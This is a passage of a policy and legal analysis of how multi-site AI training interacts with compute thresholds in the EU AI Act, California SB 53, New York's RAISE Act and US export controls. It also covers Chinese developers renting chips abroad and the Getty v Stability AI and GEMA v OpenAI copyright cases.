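In their comment on the proposal, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks but advised BIS not to introduce the training reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was more critical. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), it agreed with the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued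 that flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

If a model-based rule requires the developer to report, the developer must still do so when it splits a training run among several cloud providers. But this protection was weakest for the customers that section 4.2(c) was about. BIS's September 2024 proposal would have required reports from American companies and people in the US, so a developer based abroad could have rented American chips without reporting anything itself. The cloud providers' reports might have been the government's only regular source of information about such a developer.

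No case of compute structuring appears to be publicly known, and Kryś and colleagues don't cite one. Google and OpenAI have both said publicly that they trained models at several sites, and they gave practical reasons, such as needing more chips than one site had. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that structuring would be rare under a working rule, because the proposal never took effect. Foreign customers had no training report to avoid, and nobody was adding up the shares of a divided run, which would have revealed it.

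## The EU, California and New York: thresholds on models

In the EU, California and New York, developers must add up the computation that goes into a model, wherever it takes place. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, the same figure as the revoked federal order. Unlike the order, none of these laws has a separate threshold for datacenters.

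### What counts towards the EU threshold

The AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is above 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3 405B used nearly four times that much. The provider of such a model, roughly the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

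The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it counts computation. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts | Doesn't count |
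| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other work that updates the parameters | Repeating calculations to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a parent model for distillation, or a model that scores answers |
| | Safety tests and other evaluations |
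| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the work of generating all 100.

The rule on merged parameters also covers low-communication training. The Commission counts the computation behind all the parameters that go into an average, so a developer using DiLoCo could not claim that every site trained a separate model.

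Developers may find it easier to stay under the threshold by using the exception for distillation than by splitting a run. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, the parent. A developer could train a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it private, and release a smaller model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate its training data. The Commission could still classify the smaller model as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities. The rules might also cover the parent, because the Commission treats internal use of a model as a release if that use is essential to a service for others.

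A provider can estimate the total from its hardware or from the model's size. For a standard model that uses all its parameters for every token, the second method usually assumes six operations per parameter per token. Operations count equally whatever the precision of the numbers, so training with 8-bit numbers doesn't lower the total. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so a provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could be slightly above the threshold without knowing it.

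The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total, including during later training. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes how the provider calculated it. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

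These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The two state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the US. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

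The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer might leave the operations used to generate it out of the total.

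All frontier developers in California must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. "Large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

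New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version covered only models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million. The amendment replaced that definition with California's and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the later date gives developers more time to prepare.

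The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state.

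Neither state requires a developer to report how much computation it used. California's report for each model includes the release date, languages and intended uses. New York's disclosure statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, although the new office can ask for more, which could include the computation used. For now, only the EU's regulator has a right to be told the total routinely.

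Congress doesn't appear to have overridden either state law as of early December 2026, but members of both parties have tried. A House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws too (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

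Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass major AI legislation before the November elections. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse. In December 2025, President Trump had also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't repeal them. If Congress overrode the California and New York laws without setting its own model-based threshold, the US would have no general threshold left for a multi-site run to cross.

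### One developer, three sites

Suppose a large company trains a model on 40,000 H100s at each of three sites for 73 days. The Commission's hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve:

120,000 × 6.3 million × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The first number is the total number of chips, so the result is the same whether the chips are at one site or three. If the sites have different chips, the developer uses a weighted average of the chips' speeds.

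Each site performs 10^26 operations, which equals the California and New York thresholds but does not exceed them. Both laws count operations for the whole model, so the run is above their thresholds. Under the AI Act, even one site's share would be ten times the threshold.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the run relative to the threshold | 30 times | 3 times | 3 times |
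| Does the number of sites matter? | No | No | No |
| Does location matter? | The model must be on the EU market, but the chips can be anywhere | The text has no rule on where training happens | Development, deployment or operation must be at least partly in New York |
| An early duty for this developer | Notify the Commission | Publish a safety framework | File a disclosure statement |
| Does the regulator routinely learn the total? | Yes | No | Only if the new office asks for it |
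| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

New York's RAISE Act is the only one of the three laws that could apply because of where a site is. One site in New York would probably be enough for the act to cover the model, but so would offering the model there. Spreading a run over more sites can therefore only make the act more likely to apply.

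### Three companies, one site each

Responsibility is harder to assign if three companies each run one of the sites and contribute 10^26 operations.

Under the AI Act, if one company hires the other two to develop the model and then releases it, that company is the provider. If the three form a consortium, the Commission will usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but may decide that the consortium itself is. In each case, the provider is responsible for the full 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

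The companies could also take turns, each continuing to train the model it received from the last. Under the Commission's guideline, a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. The second company would add as much computation as the first had used, and the third would add half of what the first two had used together. Both additions exceed a third, so either company would become a provider if it released its version in the EU.

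SB 53 is less clear. It defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the threshold. It doesn't define "person". The joint model is clearly a frontier model, but each company could argue that it used only 10^26 operations itself and so isn't a frontier developer. A court might reject that argument, because whoever started the project intended to use the full amount, and the legislature asked for a liberal reading that serves the law's purposes. The ambiguity doesn't arise when one company divides a run among its own sites.

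New York defines a developer the same way, but its definition of "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". The three companies would probably count as one developer that used 3 × 10^26 operations.

The revenue test could leave a gap in both states. A new joint venture might have no revenue of its own. Its affiliates' revenue counts too, but an affiliate has to control the venture, be under its control or share a controlling owner with it. If three companies each own a third, perhaps none of them is an affiliate. The venture would then avoid the duties for large developers and the civil penalties in SB 53, which apply only to large developers. New York's officials could try to treat the three companies as the developer and add up their revenues, but nobody has tested this reading.

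### How regulators could check the total

The European Commission learns the total computing used to train a model mainly from the model's provider, and none of the three laws makes cloud companies report how much computing a customer used. If a developer leaves out one of its sites, the remaining figures may still look plausible.

Providers have to document how they trained a model and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission also expects them to record the assumptions behind their estimate. In California and New York, a developer that removes sensitive information from a published document must keep the original for five years. But the original needn't contain the total, because the developer didn't have to include it.

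The Commission can also add a model to the systemic-risk group because of its capabilities, even without knowing the total computation used to train it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. This limits what a provider can gain by understating its computation, but it works best after release, when outsiders can test the model. Neither state law gives officials a similar power.

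The penalties differ greatly. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 for every day without a required disclosure statement. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the example run would cost about $420 million. California's maximum for one violation is about 0.25% of that, so the publicity would probably harm a large developer more than the fine.

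Employees could be the best check on total training compute, since some of them can see all the sites. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's whistleblower protections, which bar employers from punishing covered employees for reporting a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports.

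But the only covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules work across the three sites would know the total but might not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act.

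By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

### Whether multi-site training defeats these thresholds

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that a developer could divide 10^26 operations in many ways and so hide the size of its training run from the government. His essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from Hyperdimensional and written soon after the veto of SB 1047, gives the example of a rule that makes datacenters check the identity of customers who use a lot of computing. A developer could split its run into three or four parts and stay below the limit at every facility.

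This is a good argument against limits on single facilities, but a cumulative threshold already counts every part of a training run. Splitting the run makes it harder to catch a developer that breaks the law, but concealing the run is still illegal. Ball isn't very worried about leading companies doing this and is thinking more of other actors. Ball also didn't know whether training would work across different companies' datacenters or different types of chip. Core Automation's run on two clusters with different equipment has since reduced that doubt.

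Ball's other objections apply to cumulative thresholds regardless of the number of sites. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including smaller ones. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on H100s cost about $140 million, and 10^25 cost about $14 million. Raising the threshold could let capable models fall below it, because developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation. Ball notes that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Models can also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, which doesn't count toward their training total.

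*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges similar weaknesses but still supports thresholds as an initial filter. On this view, regulators use the training total to decide which models to examine more closely, not to measure how dangerous a model is. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, developers can estimate the total before they start, and the high cost of training keeps most small companies and universities below the threshold. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the risk more directly, but they have no standard method, and developers can get reliable results only after training.

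Such a filter needs regular updates. The article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP three years earlier.

The AI Act uses its compute threshold more like an initial filter than the state laws do. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. In California and New York, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the laws don't cover models below that level, even dangerous ones.

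The article also lists as an advantage of thresholds that outsiders can verify them, since cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Multi-site training weakens this advantage, because an auditor would need records from every company involved and might not know which companies those are. Some proposals the article cites would have both developers and cloud companies report their computing, or would monitor use below the threshold to catch structuring. With both sets of reports, officials could compare the developer's total with the sum of the cloud companies' figures, but they would still need to check the developer's own sites separately.

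## Chinese developers training abroad and US export controls

US export controls restrict who can obtain advanced chips and where the chips can go, whereas the EU and state laws count the operations that go into a model. Several Chinese developers have therefore used chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. They could usually rent these chips legally until November 2026, but a datacenter now needs a US licence to rent them more than a fairly small amount of computing power.

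### Who trains where

Washington bars Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some older chips. But according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), US conditions have complicated shipments of one of these chips, the H200, and Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy it. A Chinese developer that wants the best Nvidia chips has to smuggle them in or use them abroad.

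The largest Chinese companies reported to train models abroad are ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that both were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian datacenters leased from non-Chinese owners. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that also names both as customers in the region. The newspaper examined 85 large datacenters in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and found that companies with Chinese customers or part-Chinese ownership had built at least 29 of them. Some of those customers may not train models there.

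The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a smaller company based in Shanghai, would rent about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta from the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which had bought them. INF Tech said it complied with US export controls and did no military research.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, of buying servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip. He wrote that it had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", as quoted in Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The word "likely" suggests that the government was surer of the access than of its purpose. Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment.

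Moonshot has also reportedly approached smaller cloud companies in Europe for chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted the chips for inference (running a finished model) but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. These inquiries don't show that Moonshot trained anything in Europe.

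Other reports suggest that chips were brought into China and used for training there. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) covers a reported deal for 32 servers, based on documents that Moonshot disputes. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek didn't comment, and Nvidia said such smuggling "seems far-fetched". Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in Shanghai, at a datacenter linked to the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

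### What crosses the border

A developer can use datacenters in another country in three ways. It can train a whole model there, do one stage of training there and another at home, or run a single synchronised job in both countries at once.

Training whole models abroad is the best documented of these. According to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the magazine Caijing, people in the datacenter business say that many Chinese AI companies now "train abroad, infer at home". They train in foreign datacenters and answer users' questions from datacenters in China, because inference can run on weaker chips.

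There is less evidence of developers dividing the stages of training between countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips to train on the data, so the data moved between countries but the training took place in one. Pre-training a model abroad and fine-tuning it in China would be easy, since the developer would only have to send the parameters once. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about half an hour to send over a 25-gigabit link like Core Automation's. Such a transfer would be hard to notice, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

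No Chinese developer appears to have publicly described or been caught running one synchronised job across a border. Core Automation's run shows that training across a border is possible with infrequent synchronisation, but there has been little reason to do it while single sites abroad had enough chips. Contracted datacenter capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2.3 gigawatts, according to research that Caijing cites. At 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, that could power about 1.3 million GB200s, though operators haven't built all of it and use much of it for other work. Johor would be convenient for a cross-border run because Singapore is just across a narrow strait, so the distance would add almost no latency.

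### The chip, the customer and the engineer

US rules can apply to a training run abroad because of where the chips go, who receives them or who helps. The strictest test is based on the recipient's headquarters. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or "Country Group D:5", which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, and dividing the order among subsidiaries in five countries doesn't remove this requirement.

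BIS stated in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A customer in Shenzhen could therefore generally rent chips that a Malaysian company had bought legally and kept in Johor, and train a model on them remotely. Caijing lists three exceptions under the rules before November 2026: companies on US sanctions or trade blacklists couldn't rent controlled chips without a licence, customers couldn't hide their ownership behind shell companies, and nobody could move the chips on to China.

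Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken US export rules. Whether it did so with the chips in Thailand depends on details that aren't public. If Moonshot or a subsidiary owned them, the supplier would have needed a licence. If Moonshot rented them from a Thai company that had imported them legally, the arrangement was probably lawful in July 2026.

On 13 May 2025, BIS slightly limited Chinese developers' freedom to rent chips abroad, in a policy statement on training AI models. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use its chips to train a model for a customer based in China or another D:5 country, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement also applied to "US persons", including American citizens working abroad, so an American engineer in Jakarta might need a licence to help with such training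 even if all the chips were already there. It didn't cover training an ordinary commercial chatbot. Because the rule depended on the customer and the purpose, spreading the work over more countries wouldn't have changed whether it applied.

### Country limits under the AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework is the clearest example of a US rule whose limits a developer could have eased by dividing a training run among countries. BIS (2025) published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. It limited chip exports by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

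The framework put few limits on the US and 18 close allies and continued to block chip exports to China and the other D:5 countries. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* explained that chips approved under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's allocation. A company with a special authorisation would have had its own allocation in each country instead.

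A developer without this authorisation that wanted 120,000 H100s outside the allied countries could not have put them all in one country, because no single country's allocation would have been large enough. It could have put 40,000 in each of three countries, if other buyers had left enough of each country's allocation unused, and used data parallelism to train one model across all three.

The largest American cloud companies would have faced percentage limits on where they put their AI computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a company with the broadest authorisation would have had to keep at least 75% of that power in the US and allied countries, and less than 7% in any other single country. A company with a million chips could have put 250,000 outside the US and allied countries, but only by spreading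 them across at least four countries. Companies from other countries, except restricted ones such as China, could have applied to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, with a separate limit for each country.

A separate exception covered small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Ten recipients could together have received about 17,000, unless BIS treated them as one. Suppliers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to JD Supra. That is about 202 H100s, so sending 1,600 in eight shipments of 200 would have avoided the advance notice but not raised the yearly limit.

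The framework didn't offer these chip allocations to Chinese companies, but it would have affected them indirectly by limiting how many chips the datacenter operators they rented from could install in one country. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, never enforced it, and formally removed it in November 2026.

### The rules since November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that removed the framework, also limited how much computing power companies based in D:5 countries or Macau can rent. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a datacenter anywhere in the world is providing them with more than 12 million TPP, or 757 H100s. BIS decides each application individually.

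The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a datacenter starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips arrive, the owner or operator must get a licence. Datacenters that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027. A few days before the rule appeared, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they expected tighter restrictions.

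Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. A company like ByteDance can use the same kind of chip to recommend TikTok videos or to train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would need to know what its customer runs as well as who the customer is.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the US are exempt but must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). For everyone else, the requirement applies from the first chip, so buying fewer chips in each country doesn't avoid it. Buying chips in a country that isn't on the list does avoid it, but the remote-access rule still applies there.

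The BIS remote-access rule has a single threshold for cluster size. A developer might try to stay below it by renting small amounts of compute in many places, but this would be hard for a run like Llama 3 405B's. At the speed per GPU that Meta achieved, 757 H100s would need about four years to finish that run. To match Meta's 16,384 GPUs with up to 757 at each site, the developer would have to use at least 22 datacenters, more than Google has tested with Decoupled DiLoCo.

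The rule also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that operate as one over a network, dividing up work and keeping copies of the same data. Twenty-two sites training one model would probably fit this description even if they synchronised infrequently, since they would all hold and regularly update copies of the same parameters. Linked sites are counted together even if they are in different countries, such as Malaysia and Thailand.

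The weak point is that 22 unrelated companies might not know about one another, as with compute structuring under the proposed reporting rule for cloud providers. But the threshold here is much lower, so a developer would have to involve many more companies. BIS requires datacenters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, which should reveal a Chinese parent but not necessarily the other 21 rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

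The Remote Access Security Act would give these controls a clearer legal basis by amending the 2018 export control law so that BIS could regulate remote access to chips in the same way as physical exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and Caijing reported in August that it was before the Senate. BIS has since issued its rule without the act, by controlling how the chips are used. The rule could therefore face legal challenges over chips that never move, and Morrison Foerster already considers some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals contestable. The act sets no limit per country or cluster, so whether splitting a training run helped would depend on the rules BIS wrote under it.

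| Rule | What it counts or tests | Would dividing a run among countries help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for chips going to Chinese companies | Headquarters of the recipient or its parent | No |
| AI Diffusion Framework, never enforced | Computing power per country, company or recipient | Yes, within the overall limits |
| May 2025 statement on training | The customer's headquarters and a military or weapons purpose | No |
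| Remote Access Security Act, not law when last reported | Nothing by itself, as it gives BIS powers | Depends on later rules |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | Computing power for D:5 and Macau customers at one datacenter or several linked ones | Only if the sites aren't linked, or if operators don't know that they are |
| November 2026 rule on five countries | Where the chips go | No, but choosing a different country might |

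### What host states can require

Countries that host the datacenters can set their own conditions, whatever US law requires. They could make operators identify their customers, report large rentals or admit inspectors. Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE have so far taken different approaches.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. This helps to stop smuggling, but it doesn't affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor, because those chips stay in Malaysia.

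Singapore's government said in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account. It does enforce its own fraud laws, and that February prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Honest paperwork is especially important in Singapore because so many chips sold through it are used in other countries. Caijing reports that customers billed there account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but more than 99% of the equipment goes elsewhere.

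The UAE has accepted controls on access to computing power as part of a deal with the US. In May 2025, the two governments announced a planned 5-gigawatt datacenter campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its security rules with those of the US, and the plan reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which would have to check their customers. The US can also restrict such projects directly, because the UAE is in another country group for which advanced chips need an export licence.

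The US government is now putting pressure on host states as well as companies. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip licensing. But a host state that wanted to help would have full authority only over sites on its own territory. If a developer split a training run between Johor and Singapore, Malaysian and Singaporean officials could each inspect the part in their own country, but they would have to share customer records to learn the run's total size.

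## Getty Images v Stability AI and the law of the place of training

A copyright claim can depend on where a developer's machines are. In January 2023, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Stability is a British company with British developers, but Getty dropped this claim at the end of the trial because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK. The court rejected Getty's separate claim that Stability infringed its copyright by offering the finished model in Britain.

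### Why Getty gave up its claim about training

The dataset behind Stable Diffusion was a list of web addresses, so someone had to download the pictures before training could start. According to Stability's account, as described in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the system stored a copy of each picture in Amazon's cloud and then made temporary copies in GPU memory. Stability accepted that at least some of the pictures came from Getty's websites. Unlicensed copying of this kind can infringe copyright under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, but only if it happens in the UK.

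The cluster belonged to Amazon and was outside the UK. For the first version of the model, Stability let two researchers from a German university group use the cluster over the internet. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) places the datacenter in the US, where Getty is pursuing the same claim about training in a separate lawsuit.

In 2023, Stability asked the judge, Joanna Smith, to reject the training claim without a trial. According to the law firm Milbank, she found "strong support" in the evidence for the view that no training had happened in the UK, but she let the claim go ahead. Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), says one reason was that Stability had its main place of business in the UK and employed many developers there, some of whom might have used the cloud clusters. She also thought Stability's documents might show more about where the work took place. Getty abandoned the claim in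 June 2025, shortly before closing submissions, citing the witnesses' evidence.

The court therefore never decided whether the training was lawful or where it took place. The judge dismissed the claim in December 2025, in the order *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025). The order records that Getty had abandoned the claim, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on it. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls the location of the computers "fatal" to the claim. That is true of this lawsuit, but another claimant could still argue that an engineer in London who starts the copying on a machine abroad is copying in the UK. The judge's refusal in 2023 to reject the claim suggests that this argument isn't hopeless.

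A claimant also needs to find out where the copying happened, and the developer has most of the records. After the judgment, Getty complained that weak transparency rules make it hard even for well-resourced companies to protect their work, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A training run across several sites would add to the difficulty, because the claimant would have to show which pictures went to which site.

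With data parallelism, a developer could send unlicensed pictures only to sites in countries that allow training on them, and licensed ones to the rest. The sites would exchange only gradients, which aren't copies of the pictures. With pipeline parallelism, only the sites that hold the first layers (and, for a language model, the last) need the original data. In either case, a site in England could do a large part of the training without storing a disputed work.

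### A model trained abroad and offered in Britain

Lewis Silkin calls Getty's remaining copyright claim a novel attempt to get round these territorial limits. The 1988 Act prohibits anyone from importing an "infringing copy" into the UK for business, or distributing one there, if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's parameters met this definition because making them had involved copying Getty's pictures.

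Stability replied that an "article" must be a physical object. The judge disagreed. Parliament wrote the Act when people kept electronic copies on floppy disks and tapes, but courts generally read statutes in light of later technology, and she saw no reason to leave copies in the cloud unprotected. A file of model parameters can therefore be an article.

But she held that an infringing copy must also have contained a copy of the work at some point. She relied on a 2004 case about Sony games, where a memory chip was an infringing copy while it briefly held a game's data. Stable Diffusion's parameters never held Getty's pictures, even briefly, and Getty didn't say they did. An expert witness pointed out that the training dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, while the parameter file for the first versions is 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times smaller. The parameters record patterns learned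 from the pictures, so copying during training didn't make the model a copy.

Getty's lawyers warned that companies could evade British copyright by copying works abroad and importing the results. The judge accepted that the Act is meant to protect copyright owners, but concluded that Parliament couldn't have intended the import rules to cover something that isn't a copy.

The judge added that if she was wrong about this, each download of the model in the UK would count as an import. People there had downloaded several versions, perhaps millions of times. But Stability's web service, DreamStudio, ran on servers abroad and sent users only the finished images. Getty accepted that no copy of the model entered the UK this way, and the judge held that a service of this kind could never infringe the import rules.

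Getty won part of its trade mark claim. Some versions of Stable Diffusion produced images with Getty's or iStock's watermark, and the judge found enough evidence that this had happened in the UK. The place of training was irrelevant to this claim because trade mark law covers the use of a mark in the UK.

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim, because no court had considered the issue and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal would hear Getty's case that week. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. The appeal can't settle whether the training was lawful, because Getty gave up that claim.

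If Getty wins, a developer that trains a model on unlicensed copies in another country could infringe British copyright by letting people in Britain download it. A developer that kept the same model on foreign servers and sold access over the internet wouldn't infringe these import rules, so they would be stricter for companies that publish their parameters than for those that keep them private.

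### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the English judgment, a German court ruled against OpenAI because its models contained song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, had sued over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* identifies the defendants as the American company OpenAI LLC and its Irish subsidiary.

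The Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. It treated both the memorised text in the model and the text delivered to the user as reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). An exception for text and data mining covered copying to assemble the training data, but not training the model. The court awarded GEMA damages and information about the infringements. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it also ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before a higher court.

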